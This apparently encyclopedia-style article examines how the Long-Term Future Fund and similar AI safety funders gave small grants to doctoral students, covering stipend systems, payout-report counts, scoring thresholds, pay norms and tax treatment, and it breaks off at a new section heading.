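# Small grants to doctoral students from the Long-Term Future Fund and similar AI safety funders

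## How doctoral students are paid, and who the small funders are

The Long-Term Future Fund was a donation-supported fund that ran from 2017 to 2026 and made grants to people working on dangers to humanity as a whole. In its last years it focused mostly on dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some recipients were doctoral students, and others wanted to become one. The fund gave them extra money to live on, or paid for relief from teaching, a few months between two scholarships, computing time, or a period of research before they applied to a university. Most of these grants were small compared with the cost of a whole doctorate, and their value to a student depended on what universities and governments were already paying for.

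### Tuition, stipends and the people who pay them

A doctorate, or PhD (Oxford calls it a DPhil), is a research degree that takes roughly three to six years of full-time work under a supervisor. The main costs are tuition, which is the fee the university charges, and the student's living costs, which a funder normally covers with a regular allowance called a stipend. The supervisor's research grants or a departmental budget usually pay for conference travel, equipment and computing.

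Departments pay teaching assistants to mark work, run laboratory sessions or teach classes. Supervisors pay research assistants out of a research grant to work on the project it supports, and this work often becomes part of the student's thesis. A fellowship or scholarship pays the student without requiring work in return, and may come from the university, a government body, a charity or a company. The remaining students live on savings, loans, family money or a job.

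Teaching to fund a doctorate takes hours away from research. A research assistantship doesn't, but it narrows the student's topic, since the supervisor has promised the sponsor a particular piece of work. Adam Gleave, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, saw this narrowing in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021), a public account of a batch of grants, he wrote that many doctoral students ended up in laboratories working on subjects unrelated to AI safety. He had advised applicants to care more about the quality of a programme than about whether it let them pursue the topics they thought important.

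### The American package

Science departments in the United States usually decide on admission and funding together. According to NC State's *Financial Aid and Cost*, the computer science department at North Carolina State University offers four years of tuition, health insurance and a stipend to every doctoral student who enters in the autumn and asks for support. In return, the student works 20 hours a week as a teaching assistant for the department or a research assistant for a professor. Students pay their own fees. According to Princeton University's *Funding*, computer science doctoral students there pay no tuition, with rare exceptions, and receive a stipend for five years if they pass the programme's milestones. A fellowship normally pays for the first year and assistantships for the rest.

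The table below shows how far computer science depends on such jobs nationally. Its figures come from *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, published by the federal government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), and cover people who finished a doctorate in 2024.

| Main source of support (per cent) | All fields | Computer science | Computer science: US citizens and permanent residents | Computer science: temporary visa holders |
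|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistantship or traineeship | 36.1 | 57.7 | 48.8 | 63.8 |
| Teaching assistantship | 20.4 | 15.9 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| Fellowship, scholarship or dissertation grant | 24.2 | 14.9 | 20.0 | 11.4 |
| Own resources | 15.0 | 7.5 | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| Employer or other | 4.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.7 |

Visa holders made up about six in ten of the computer scientists, and 83 per cent of them relied mainly on an assistantship. Hardly any paid their own way. So a foreign student who gets into an American computer science department generally gets some kind of salary too. Funding was quite different in other subjects, with 63 per cent of mathematicians depending mainly on teaching and 47 per cent of those with doctorates in education mainly on their own money. The survey counts only people who finished, so it misses anyone who turned down a place or dropped out for lack of money.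 Even for those it counts, the "main source" may have been too little to live on.

### The British studentship, and the student from abroad

The main public funder of doctorates in Britain is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government body that brings together the research councils. Students cannot apply to UKRI. It gives money to universities, which advertise the funded places, called studentships, and choose the students. A studentship covers fees and a stipend, usually for three to four years. The University of Nottingham's *Doctoral Training Programmes* page describes the stipend as "a tax-free form of salary". UKRI sets the minimum stipend every year (£21,805 for 2026–27). Under its *Guidance for training grant holders*, a university can often also use the grant for conference fees, fieldwork or specialist equipment.

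UKRI funded 5,115 of the 29,445 new doctoral students in Britain in 2024–25, or 17 per cent, down from 21 per cent nine years earlier, according to its statistics for 2015 to 2025. The other 24,330 had university scholarships, had money from charities, employers or foreign governments, or paid for themselves. UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council, the research council closest to AI, supported 3,210 new students in 2015–16 and 1,992 in 2024–25. Part of that fall is temporary, because only 42 of the 65 training centres in the council's latest funding round took students in 2024–25.

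Students from abroad have a harder time getting funded. British universities charge a lower "home" fee to people who meet rules on nationality, immigration status and residence, and a higher international fee to everyone else. International students have been able to hold a full studentship since the 2021–22 intake, but UKRI (2021) told universities that they could use its grants to pay only the home fee. A university that wants an international student must find the rest elsewhere. Nottingham has top-ups for this purpose and tells applicants to ask each programme about them. UKRI also normally limits international students to 30 per cent of each programme's yearly intake, as *MRC studentships* sets out for medical research.

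A department can still admit the student, because British universities commonly decide admission and funding separately. The University of Cambridge's *Postgraduate Offer Conditions Guide* for 2026–27 entry describes a conditional offer that includes a financial condition alongside any academic one. The applicant must sign an undertaking to have enough money for fees and living costs throughout the course. For a full-time PhD, the minimum is three times the sum of the first year's fee and a year's estimated living costs. The university confirms the place only after the applicant has met every condition, and neither it nor the student's college promises help if the money later runs out. Applicants still waiting for the result of an outside funding application should not sign unless they could cover the full cost themselves.

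An applicant can therefore have an offer from a leading university but no funding to take it up. One person the Long-Term Future Fund supported in 2021 had five offers, including ones from Oxford, Cambridge, University College London and Imperial College. Gleave noted in the fund's May 2021 account that after Brexit there was little doctoral funding in Britain for people who were not British citizens, and that the awards they were still eligible for had closed earlier in the year. Waiting for the next round would have delayed the doctorate by a year.

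Cambridge's calculation also covers only three years, and many students need longer. They may stay registered for up to four years, but many funders stop paying after three or three and a half. The university does not normally charge its fee in the extra time, but students still have to cover living expenses for six months to a year. The calculation makes no allowance for inflation either, so a student who met the minimum exactly could run short.

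### The kinds of small grant

Small grants help fill these gaps. A top-up adds money to a student's existing stipend. A teaching buyout replaces a student's teaching pay so that the student can do research instead. Bridge funding covers the time between two positions or funding sources, such as the months between a late offer and the first scholarship payment. A grant for research costs pays for expenses such as computing time, equipment or conference travel. A research period before a PhD is several months of paid research or study meant to prepare someone for doctoral work. The Long-Term Future Fund also paid for whole years of a few doctorates, which is a much larger commitment.

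The usefulness of each kind of grant depends on the country and the subject. A teaching buyout makes most sense where students support themselves by teaching, as most American doctoral students in mathematics do. On terms like North Carolina State's, it could free 20 hours a week. But a teaching job there also covers tuition and health insurance, so a grant that replaced only the stipend could leave the student worse off unless the department agreed to keep providing the rest. Bridge funding suits Britain, where funding runs for a fixed term and deadlines are early. Grants for research before a PhD go to people who are not yet students and so cannot get a studentship or an assistantship.

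Multi-year fellowships select a cohort once a year, with candidates competing for a set number of places, and give every winner the same package. The University of Warwick's *EPSRC Doctoral Scholarships* are typical. For 2026–27, the university expected to award at least 25 to applicants in science, engineering and medicine, up to 30 per cent of them from overseas. The awards cover full fees and a stipend at UKRI's rate for three and a half or four years. Such schemes don't offer smaller grants to students who need only one more term of funding or money to rent a graphics processor.

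From 2021, applicants to EA Funds, the organisation that ran the Long-Term Future Fund, could usually apply at any time and ask for the amount they needed. EA Funds announced that year that it was dropping its application rounds and aimed to decide most cases within 21 days. It said it would fund student scholarships, teaching buyouts and top-ups for poorly paid academics, among other things, and would consider grants from $1,000 to $500,000, sometimes more. The Long-Term Future Fund later announced a trial return to dated rounds for early 2025.

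### The Long-Term Future Fund and its neighbours

The Long-Term Future Fund was the part of EA Funds devoted to risks to humanity's long-run future. EA Funds grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers will do the most good. Anyone could give to the fund, and many individuals did, but it relied heavily on one foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the foundation's share of the fund's 2022 money as about 45 per cent, while the fund manager Linchuan Zhang, who posts as Linch, put it at 40 (Linch, 2023). In 2023 the foundation replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match of two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to a ceiling, partly to help the fund become more independent. About five fund managers at a time, plus guests, decided who got the money. Most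 judged applications alongside jobs doing research or running organisations, and one guest in 2023 was a doctoral student. Linch said they aimed to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology and to build a community of people working to protect humanity's future. By August 2026, when the managers stepped back and the fund closed, EA Funds counted more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each.

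Other funders made grants in the same field, some of them small. They include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Among the newest are Lightcone Commons, which the Long-Term Future Fund's managers described in *Closing the LTFF*, and the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds' own successor to the LTFF.

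## What the payout reports record about doctoral students

The Long-Term Future Fund never published a list of the doctoral students it supported. Outsiders have to piece one together from the payout reports, in which the fund's managers accounted for the grants of a given period, and from a database that EA Funds kept for all its funds. In 2021 the managers changed what they published, which made grants to students much harder to recognise.

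### From reasoned reports to single lines

The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report covers 27 grants made since the previous November. It lists the recipients, amounts and purposes, then gives accounts of individual grants, each signed by a fund manager. Adam Gleave spends several paragraphs on the $250,000 grant to Amon Elders, the applicant who had five offers but no funding for any of them. He discusses Elders's degrees and research experience, the fit with the proposed supervisor, and his own worry that the thesis might end up on a topic of little use. Other accounts include a note when a manager stayed out of the vote. The managers showed each grantee the text before publishing it.

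Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced in the next report, *July 2021*, that public reports had become optional for people who received money from EA Funds. The accounts in that report are still long. By the end of the year they were getting shorter because the fund was making more grants and its managers had little time, not because of privacy. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues expected to write one sentence about most future grants and to save longer explanations for large or unusually interesting ones.

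The Long-Term Future Fund's report for January 2022 to April 2023 covers 327 grants, and Bergal and colleagues explained about 15 of them. Nearly all the others they made public appear only in a table that gives a name, a short description, an amount and a month. The next report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covers May 2023 to March 2024 and explains seven of 141 grants. The closest either report comes to explaining a doctoral grant is its account of $40,680 for a master's student at Stanford. The fund has therefore published no reasoning for any doctoral grant it disclosed after 2021.

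Zhang and colleagues explained that the managers usually took the phrases describing grants from the applications, changing them only for clarity or when the plan had changed. Some applicants wrote two full sentences and named a supervisor, while others wrote almost nothing. The only public explanation for a $6,500 grant to Egor Zverev in September 2022 is "PhD program support".

EA Funds' *Grants Database* gives even less detail but covers a longer period. It lists 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025 across EA Funds' four funds, including those for animal welfare and global health, and anyone can download it as a spreadsheet. Each entry gives the grant's fund, recipient, date and size, with a short summary. The report by Zhang and colleagues appears to be the last full payout report, and its table stops in April 2024, so the database is the main public source for the Long-Term Future Fund's last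 two years.

### Grants the public cannot see

The payout reports omit some grants at the recipient's request. Two grantees asked for this in the second half of 2021, and 52 did between January 2022 and April 2023. Those 52 received $1.41 million in total, about an eighth of what the fund paid out in that period. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 13 grantees who received a total of $529,819 asked for no public report. Another 25, who received a total of $790,251, appear in the table without their names.

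No one outside the fund can tell how many of the anonymous grants went to doctoral students. If students were as common among them as among the public grants, there would be three or four more student grants from 2022 to 2024. Students may have been more common, since they can have reasons to keep a funder's name from a department or future employer. Linchuan Zhang, who wrote most of the last report, suspected that some people asked for anonymity only because a public funding source can be a nuisance, which had turned him slightly against anonymous grants. At least one of his fellow managers disagreed.

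Even before 2021, the managers could refer an application to a private donor, whose grants did not have to be publicly reported, or make a grant without publishing the recipient's name. Referrals to other funders continued afterwards. Students funded through referrals would not appear in the fund's totals.

### Counting the doctoral grants

Doctoral grants can still be counted from the five reports covering November 2020 to April 2024. A grant counts if it was publicly described as supporting PhD or DPhil study, a doctoral student's work, or preparation for a PhD. For May 2021, the count uses only the list of purposes at the head of the report. For the other reports, it uses anything printed about the grant. Amounts are those in the payout reports. Grants for master's degrees are excluded, even where the student hoped to go on to a doctorate. So is a grant of $28,320 to James Bernardi, who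 was to work alongside a DPhil candidate but was not described as one himself.

By this rule the fund made 34 doctoral grants worth $1,394,679. That is about 6 per cent of the 547 grants in the five reports, and about the same share of the money.

| Kind of grant | Grants | Total | Median | Range | AI / biosecurity / other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees or living costs for a year or more, or to finish | 8 | $876,718 | $95,000 | $50,000–$250,000 | 7 / 0 / 1 |
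| Top-ups, including money to save the student time | 4 | $155,399 | $30,935 | $8,000–$85,530 | 4 / 0 / 0 |
| Relief from teaching | 1 | $64,000 | – | – | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Bridge funding | 1 | $18,000 | – | – | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| Research costs | 1 | $11,440 | – | – | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Research or study before a PhD | 4 | $43,897 | $11,889 | $1,100–$19,020 | 3 / 0 / 1 |
| Support for a doctorate, use not stated | 15 | $225,225 | $7,875 | $2,305–$63,259 | 9 / 3 / 3 |
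| All | 34 | $1,394,679 | $18,510 | $1,100–$250,000 | 24 / 4 / 6 |

Eight grants that paid for a substantial part of a doctorate made up 63 per cent of the money, and the Elders grant alone made up 18 per cent. Half of all the grants were under $19,000. The purpose of a grant is most often unclear when the grant is small. Eleven of the fifteen grants in the row for unstated uses were for less than $12,000, though the other four account for about two thirds of that row's money. Some of the fifteen were surely top-ups or equipment money. For example, a grant of $11,579 to Ondrej Bajgar was to support two years of a doctorate at Oxford, so it could only have been an addition to other funding. But the published line doesn't show what he was to spend it on, and the same is true of the rest of the row. The single entries for teaching, bridging and research costs are therefore a poor guide to how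 often the fund paid for such things.

AI accounts for 24 of the grants and 85 per cent of the money. This includes technical work on AI safety, AI governance (the study of how governments and companies should control the technology), AI forecasting and one thesis on the theory of agents. Four grants, worth $89,800, went to biosecurity (protection against pandemics and engineered diseases), counting an economics student's work on forecasting and pandemics that may not belong there. The remaining six, worth $119,025, include an economist's study of how long laws last, research on public attitudes to the risk of human extinction, and two entries, one of them Zverev's, that are too vague to classify.

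Three of the 34 grants count only on a generous reading of their entries. Two entries mention only a "dissertation", a word that British universities also use for master's work, but one grant covers 25 months and the other is worth $60,000, so both look like doctorates. The third paid for a Harvard economics course to strengthen an application to "graduate school", which in American economics usually means a PhD. Excluding all three leaves 31 grants worth $1,189,122.

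The 34 grants went to at most 32 people, because Kai Sandbrink and Francis Rhys Ward each appear twice. Ten of the grants are anonymous, and one person could have received more than one of them.

### Why the count is a minimum

The five reports cover November 2020 to April 2024, about three and a half of the fund's nine years, and 547 of its more than 820 grants. The count leaves out grants from outside that period, though the fund was already helping doctoral students before it. In May 2021 Gleave referred to earlier supplementary grants to graduate students and named Vincent Luczkow as one recipient.

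Even within those years, the count includes a student only if the text mentions the doctorate. Josiah Lopez-Wild received $8,000 in January 2023 as a "PhD student working on research related to AI Safety", and that grant counts. Eight months earlier the fund had bought him a computer for $2,500, but the line for that grant mentions a summer fellowship and some programming and not a doctorate, so it doesn't count. In November 2023 Scott Viteri received $10,000 for a year's computing and Felix Binder received $2,000 for an experiment, with no mention of whether either was a student. People asking for computing time or travel money had no particular reason to describe their degree, so the count is most likely to miss those grants.

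The reports from the second half of 2021 give some idea of how many students are missed in this way, since they print a purpose line and, usually, an explanation. Nine grants in the July and December reports meet the rule, three of them only because of the explanation. The purpose line for Zach Freitas-Groff, a doctoral student in economics at Stanford, is about gathering data on laws. David Reber's is about "strategic outsourcing", and only the explanation mentions that he was doing a doctorate at Columbia. Benedikt Hoeltgen's is a salary for AI safety research, which Gleave, in the explanation, expected to help him get into a good PhD programme. With purpose lines alone, a third of the doctoral grants in those reports would have been missed. If the same share was missed from 2022 onwards, the 21 grants found in that period would represent about 30, though nine grants are a small base for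 this estimate.

That correction doesn't account for how sharply the numbers fall:

| Period | Doctoral grants | All grants | Share | Median doctoral grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 to December 2021 | 13 | 79 | 16% | $41,869 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 19 | 327 | 6% | $8,000 |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | 2 | 141 | 1% | $58,023 |

Shorter descriptions explain part of the drop from 16 to 6 per cent, but they can hardly explain the further drop to 1 per cent, since applicants in the last period often wrote more about their plans than those in 2022 had. Money had also become scarcer, and from late 2022 the managers raised the funding bar, the expected value a grant had to reach. In the same period they were paying many more people for research outside universities, often after a training programme. That would have lowered the share of doctoral grants even if their number had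 held steady, but the number fell too. The only two doctoral grants from May 2023 onwards each paid for a full year of tuition and living costs, and the grants of a few thousand dollars that were common the year before no longer appear in the public record. The tables don't show whether the fund stopped making these smaller grants or students stopped mentioning their degrees.

The count also leaves out grants to professors. In the spring of 2021 the fund awarded up to $200,000 for new doctoral students and computing to David Krueger, who was setting up an AI safety laboratory at Cambridge. This grant isn't counted because the fund paid the laboratory and didn't choose the students. A total of the doctorates the fund helped support would have to include Krueger's students, but no report names them.

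### Figures that do not agree

Public sources list very different amounts for Sandbrink, who was starting a DPhil in experimental psychology at Oxford with a project on AI. The July 2021 report lists $4,950, while a copy of the grants database lists about $78,000, paid to an Oxford department. The table for 2022 and early 2023 has an April 2022 entry of $3,950 for "starting funds", whose description repeats the wording of the 2021 grant and then breaks off mid-phrase.

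The smaller 2021 figure for Sandbrink, $4,950, is not a misprint in the report, because the 18 grants listed there add up to the printed total of $982,469 only with that figure. The managers also left it unchanged when they later corrected other entries in the report. They cut the amount for a forecasting tournament from $572,000 to $200,000 after another donor had paid for the rest, and in September 2022 they added that one grantee had not taken his money. Still, $78,000 looks like funding for several years of study, and $4,950 looks like help with a move. The likeliest explanation may be that the database attached a later, larger grant to the same project, but nothing the fund published confirms this. With the larger sum in place of $4,950, the total for the 34 grants would be about $1.47 million, and Sandbrink would probably move from the row for unstated uses to the one for whole years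 of a doctorate. If the April 2022 entry is the same grant listed twice, there are only 33 grants.

Other sums in the reports are also inconsistent. For January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal and colleagues give $12.6 million in the heading, $13.0 million as the amount recommended and $12.16 million as the amount paid. Recommended and paid amounts can legitimately differ, but the heading matches neither. One grantee, funded for work on the regulation of prediction markets, is listed at $71,000 in the text and $138,000 in the table of the same report. The heading of the December 2021 report gives a total $42,000 higher than the one printed a few lines below it.

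The discrepancies arise partly because the reports list awards, not payments. The managers warned in May 2021 that some amounts were still uncertain. In the second half of that year, grantees withdrew from three approved grants worth $102,000. Later, the Stanford master's student finished early and didn't need all of his money. The published figure for a single student is therefore best read as what the fund agreed to pay. The discrepancies don't change the broad pattern, in which a few large grants made up most of the money and many small ones the rest, but they are a good reason not to rely on any one entry.

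## How the Long-Term Future Fund chose, sized and paid grants

One fund manager usually investigated each application to the Long-Term Future Fund, and several voted on it. Doctoral students went through much the same procedure as people founding an organisation. The score an applicant needed changed a good deal between 2020 and 2023, though the scoring method changed little.

### From application to assessment

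Until 2021 the fund made its decisions in rounds. Asya Bergal, who joined in June 2020 and later chaired the fund, recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that there were three a year, each with about 50 applications and about $450,000 in grants. A student who missed the 13 June 2021 deadline on the calendar EA Funds published for 2021 and 2022 could not apply again until 3 October and might not get an answer until 29 October, after most British universities had started their year. EA Funds did offer to speed up urgent applications. It also cut its minimum grant from $10,000 to $1,000, which mattered to students because at least half of the doctoral grants in the payout report for 2022 and early 2023 were below the old minimum.

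When EA Funds dropped the rounds later in 2021, it aimed to decide every application within 42 days and most within 21, and said that urgent ones might take only a few days. It missed the 21-day target between January 2022 and April 2023, when the median response took 29 days, according to Bergal and colleagues. That was still quick enough to help a student who had lost a scholarship in August.

The managers rejected some applications without a full evaluation, including 33 of 129 in the spring round of 2021 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021). Each remaining application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who read it in detail and often interviewed the applicant. The investigator might also read the applicant's earlier work and contact referees or outside experts before writing a short assessment and giving a score from −5 to +5, where zero meant the grant was expected to have no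 effect. Other managers could then add their own scores, and the grant went ahead if the average passed a threshold, according to Linch.

Replying to a critic who thought the fund lacked the time to vet people its managers didn't know, one manager estimated that doing so properly took at least five extra hours per applicant, and often ten, and expected the average grant to do harm without that work. By early 2023 the fund was receiving 90 applications a month. If it rejected a quarter of them without a full review and the rest all came from strangers, five hours each would add up to about 340 hours a month, or two full-time jobs, for a group of mostly part-time managers. Applicants whom the managers or their contacts already knew took much less time to assess, which must have helped students already in the AI safety or effective altruism communities.

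Under its eligibility rules, the fund asked applicants for evidence that they had the skills for the work or study they planned. People asking for career support also had to show a strong interest in a subject such as AI risk or biosecurity, either through past experience or by showing in their application that they knew the field. They did not need to share the fund's aim of improving the long-term future.

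The most detailed published account of a decision to fund a degree after 2021 is about Gabriel Mukobi, the Stanford master's student whose tuition the fund helped pay. Zhang and colleagues wrote that he had top marks and had founded and led Stanford's student group on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Some managers doubted his proposed research, but they didn't think this was decisive for a grant meant to build skills. They compared him with the weakest applicants they would otherwise have funded from MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. They thought he was better than the typical MATS graduate at finding his own direction, and that a master's student would have more social support than someone working alone. But he might get less mentoring on alignment, and they weren't sure how much master's degrees were worth funding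 in general.

The managers also disagreed about how willing to be to fund research outside universities and other organisations. In a public question session (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020), Adam Gleave's view was that people rarely do great work independently, so he wanted a good reason why an applicant could not join an organisation. Some of his colleagues worried more about the incentives in established institutions, especially academia, and were more willing to fund independent research. A student's chances could therefore depend partly on which managers assessed the application.

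### Keen managers and conflicted ones

Zhang and colleagues wrote that the fund's managers tended to favour a grant when one of them was very excited about it and the others were neutral. The managers were looking for a few projects with very large effects, and thought one person's enthusiasm was a better sign of these than mild approval from everyone. In one case they paid $99,330 to a group that ran AI safety websites, although two managers who had examined the proposal closely were not convinced that it met the funding bar.

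Averaging the scores could let one strong supporter get a grant approved, but raising the threshold made this harder, even if the managers' scoring habits stayed the same. Suppose four managers voted and one gave the maximum of 5. With the threshold of 2.0 that the fund used until November 2022, the grant needed an average of about 1.0 from the other three. At the 2.9 in force in August 2023, it needed about 2.2, so the others had to be fairly keen too. The higher threshold also made it easier for one strong objection to block a grant. Three scores of 4 and one of −3 average 2.25, which was enough in early 2022 but not a year later.

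One respondent in the 2020 session called the averaging method nearly optimal and suggested lowering the threshold a little. Gleave was less certain and proposed reviewing grants on which managers had disagreed widely, to find out whether the fund should follow a consensus or back anything that one manager was excited about.

Some managers had conflicts of interest, which were hard to avoid in such a small field. They sometimes stayed out of a vote, but the fund had no blanket rule against grants with a possible conflict. In 2020 the head of EA Funds, Jonas Vollmer, said that the fund relied on safeguards to keep conflicts from affecting decisions. He recalled one earlier case that the fund might not have handled well, and he hoped to publish an updated policy. Bergal also worked for Open Philanthropy, the fund's largest donor. In the reports Bergal and colleagues wrote for 2021 and later,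 Bergal's accounts of grants include a warning that the fund's decision on an application did not indicate the applicant's chances at Open Philanthropy.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which shared some grantmakers with the Long-Term Future Fund, adopted almost the same method. Its *Our grantmaking process* states that other reviewers did further checks after the vote, and that the threshold was likely between 2.5 and 3.

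### A bar that moved with the money

The managers tried to fund every application above their bar, with no fixed number of places for students or anyone else, and raised the bar when money ran short. They might spread spending over a few months, but they did not normally save money from a good year for a bad one. As a result, a student could be refused in September 2023 with an application that would have succeeded eighteen months earlier.

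The table combines figures from payout reports by Bergal and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues with the thresholds that Linch published. The monthly figure for the last period is the average for the 825 applications decided in those eleven months.

| Period | Applications a month | Accepted, excluding desk rejections | Accepted, of all applications | Average score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
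| July to December 2021 | 35 | 54% | not published | 2.0 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 69 in 2022, 90 in 2023 | 50.0% | 37.4% | 2.0, then 2.5 from November 2022 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 75 | 23.7% | 19.3% | 2.5, then 2.9 or more, then about 2.5 again |

The 54 per cent funding rate of late 2021 was unusually high. That spring, the managers had expected to fund only 20 to 30 of the 96 applications left after desk rejection, or 21 to 31 per cent. The fund received two large grants from institutional donors at the end of the year. So the low rate of 2023–24 was partly a return to earlier levels.

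The fall after April 2023 came from the fund approving fewer applications, about 14 a month compared with 20 in the previous period. A rise in applications doesn't explain it, since the fund was deciding fewer a month than it had received early that year. The fund had first raised its bar at the end of 2022, when there was less money for work on the long-term future. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were among the largest donors to effective altruism, had collapsed that November. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants they had made earlier in 2022, assuming that managers had scored consistently. They may not have, because the managers had warned, when they still worked in rounds, that scores from different times were not directly comparable.

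By July 2023 the fund had $992,870 in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month. The managers put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of the applications that passed the funding bar, expecting to fund several of them later. Zhang and colleagues reported that the bar peaked in about September 2023 and that donations had since lowered it to its early 2023 level. The managers set a somewhat higher bar for projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, because other funders had started to support such work.

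### Students near the line

To show donors what their donations would fund, the managers published lists of fictional applications based on real ones. For the first list, in August 2023, Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and Linch then picked applications at random from different parts of the ranking, and Linch blended details from them.

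The fund would have given a physics doctoral student a four-month stipend of $7,500 to move into AI safety even if it had only $1 million for six months. Another student asked for only $2,000 to present an alignment paper at a prestigious conference, but the managers did not think the research mattered much. The fund would have paid for that trip only with a budget of $10 million and a lower bar than it had ever used. The same group included requests for $12,000 for a master's degree in philosophy and $75,000 for one in conflict and security.

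Linch also described a common type of borderline applicant, who was about to graduate or had recently graduated from a leading university and wanted funding for 6 to 12 months of research that a mentor liked but the managers did not. The typical application of this type would have just passed the bar before November 2022 and just missed it afterwards. Many people who want research experience before a doctorate fit that description.

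The second list, from November 2023, contained only applications the fund had narrowly rejected. One applicant wanted $100,000 for the last 16 months of a doctorate and had shifted its topic towards alignment. Another asked for $7,000 to spend four months turning master's research into a paper before starting a PhD. The managers said they often offered applicants less than they had requested, but that a cut of 20 per cent could make a grant unattractive to someone with other options.

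The third list, the Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, mixed applications the fund narrowly refused with ones it narrowly accepted, without saying which were which. It included $40,000 for a year's tuition and part of the stipend for a doctorate, partly funded elsewhere, on the security of new biotechnology, and $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting the behaviour of AI systems. The three lists are too short to show how often students succeeded, but they show that paying for years of a doctorate remained a close decision even after the worst of the funding shortage.

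### Seventy per cent of industry pay

Managers often aimed to pay new or unproven grantees about 70 per cent of what they would earn for similar work in industry. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager, wanted a standard that applicants could work out for themselves. He explained in the payout report by Bergal and colleagues that very low pay would send talented people into industry, while high pay with little supervision would attract people who took the money and did little work.

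For example, a researcher might be able to earn $150,000 a year at a company in the city where she plans to work. Seventy per cent of that is $105,000 a year, or $52,500 for six months. If she asked for $50,000, the manager would normally approve the request unchanged. If she asked for $80,000, the manager would consider a cut, though a strong record might justify the higher figure. If she asked for $25,000, the manager might increase the amount, but this was less likely than cutting an excessive request. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then checked the amount.

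Habryka also thought that self-employed people should earn 20 to 40 per cent more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. If the managers had added that to the $105,000, the researcher would have received between $126,000 and $147,000, which is close to her industry salary. He didn't say exactly how to combine the two principles. After FTX collapsed, he also wondered whether the fund should pay less and accept losing some talented people.

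The rule makes sense for independent researchers, who may have to choose between a grant and a job in industry. A doctoral student has already chosen lower pay for several years, and usually has a stipend. A student with the same prospects as the researcher above and a $40,000 stipend would need another $65,000 a year to reach 70 per cent of industry pay, more than twice the fund's median doctoral top-up. For top-ups, the managers could instead ask what each extra hour of research would cost.

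When a reader suggested academic salaries as a better standard, one manager replied that professors also get prestige and tenure, which the fund could not offer. The same reasoning is a good argument for paying doctoral students less than independent researchers, since students get a supervisor and a degree as well as money.

### Who received the money

EA Funds was not a separate charity. In 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran it and carried out the checks on grantees. By 2023 EA Funds' fiscal sponsor was Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that legally received donors' money. Every grantee had to report how they had spent the grant, and anyone who wanted a renewal faced a closer review of their past work.

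The fund could pay people without a charity or university behind them, which many donors avoid because such gifts may not be tax-deductible. Grants to individuals took more legal work, which the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives as one reason for closing the fund. The charity running the fund also had to be able to show a public benefit. In late 2021 the managers passed a $60,000 request for independent study to a private donor, partly because that benefit can be hard to prove. Tuition was probably an easier case, since education is a recognised charitable purpose in both Britain and the United States.

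The fund could also pay a grant to a university. It gave the University of Hong Kong $33,000 to release a lecturer, Nathaniel Sharadin, from undergraduate teaching so that he could teach AI safety to master's students. Researchers outside universities sometimes used a fiscal sponsor. Ashgro, a charity that administers grants for AI safety projects, handled $121,575 for the video maker Robert Miles. Doctoral students had less need of a sponsor because their university could administer the grant.

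The payment route could affect how much of a grant a student kept. Under section 117 of the US tax code, a student working towards a degree pays no federal income tax on scholarship money spent on tuition, required fees and books. Money for rent and food is taxable, and payment for teaching or research that the student must do in return generally is too. British tax law normally exempts scholarship income for full-time university students, including money for living costs. A $20,000 grant for living expenses would usually be worth more after tax to a student in Britain than to one in the United States.

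People who left university to do research on a grant could also owe self-employment tax, because self-employed Americans pay both the employer's and the employee's share of social insurance contributions. One commenter in the 2020 session pointed out that the payroll taxes on an ordinary job add up to a similar amount, and that employees can't take a tax deduction open to the self-employed. By the commenter's figures, working through an institution was worse financially even before the institution's charges, though the result might differ by income and country.

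A grant paid through a university could also lose value if the student's department reduced its own support. American departments commonly do this when a student wins an outside fellowship, although many let the student keep some of the gain. A top-up under such a rule could save the department money without making the student much better off. Paying the student directly did not always avoid the problem, since a department may require students to declare outside awards.

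Universities may also add an overhead charge for buildings and administration. With a 50 per cent charge, a $30,000 stipend would cost the funder $45,000. Many universities charge less on scholarships or on money from small charities, so the cost had to be settled case by case. A board member of IGDORE, an online institute for independent researchers, said in the 2020 session that such institutes usually charged much less than universities. Funders could avoid the overhead by paying an enrolled student directly.

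## Stipend top-ups and relief from teaching

A student who asks for a top-up already has a place, a supervisor and an income, and will probably finish the doctorate with or without the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers therefore had to judge what the extra money would add to the student's research. In 2021, Adam Gleave tried to estimate the monetary value of that contribution. He was a doctoral student at Berkeley when the fund's *September 2020* (2020) announced that he had become a manager, so he had some first-hand experience.

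### What an extra hour costs

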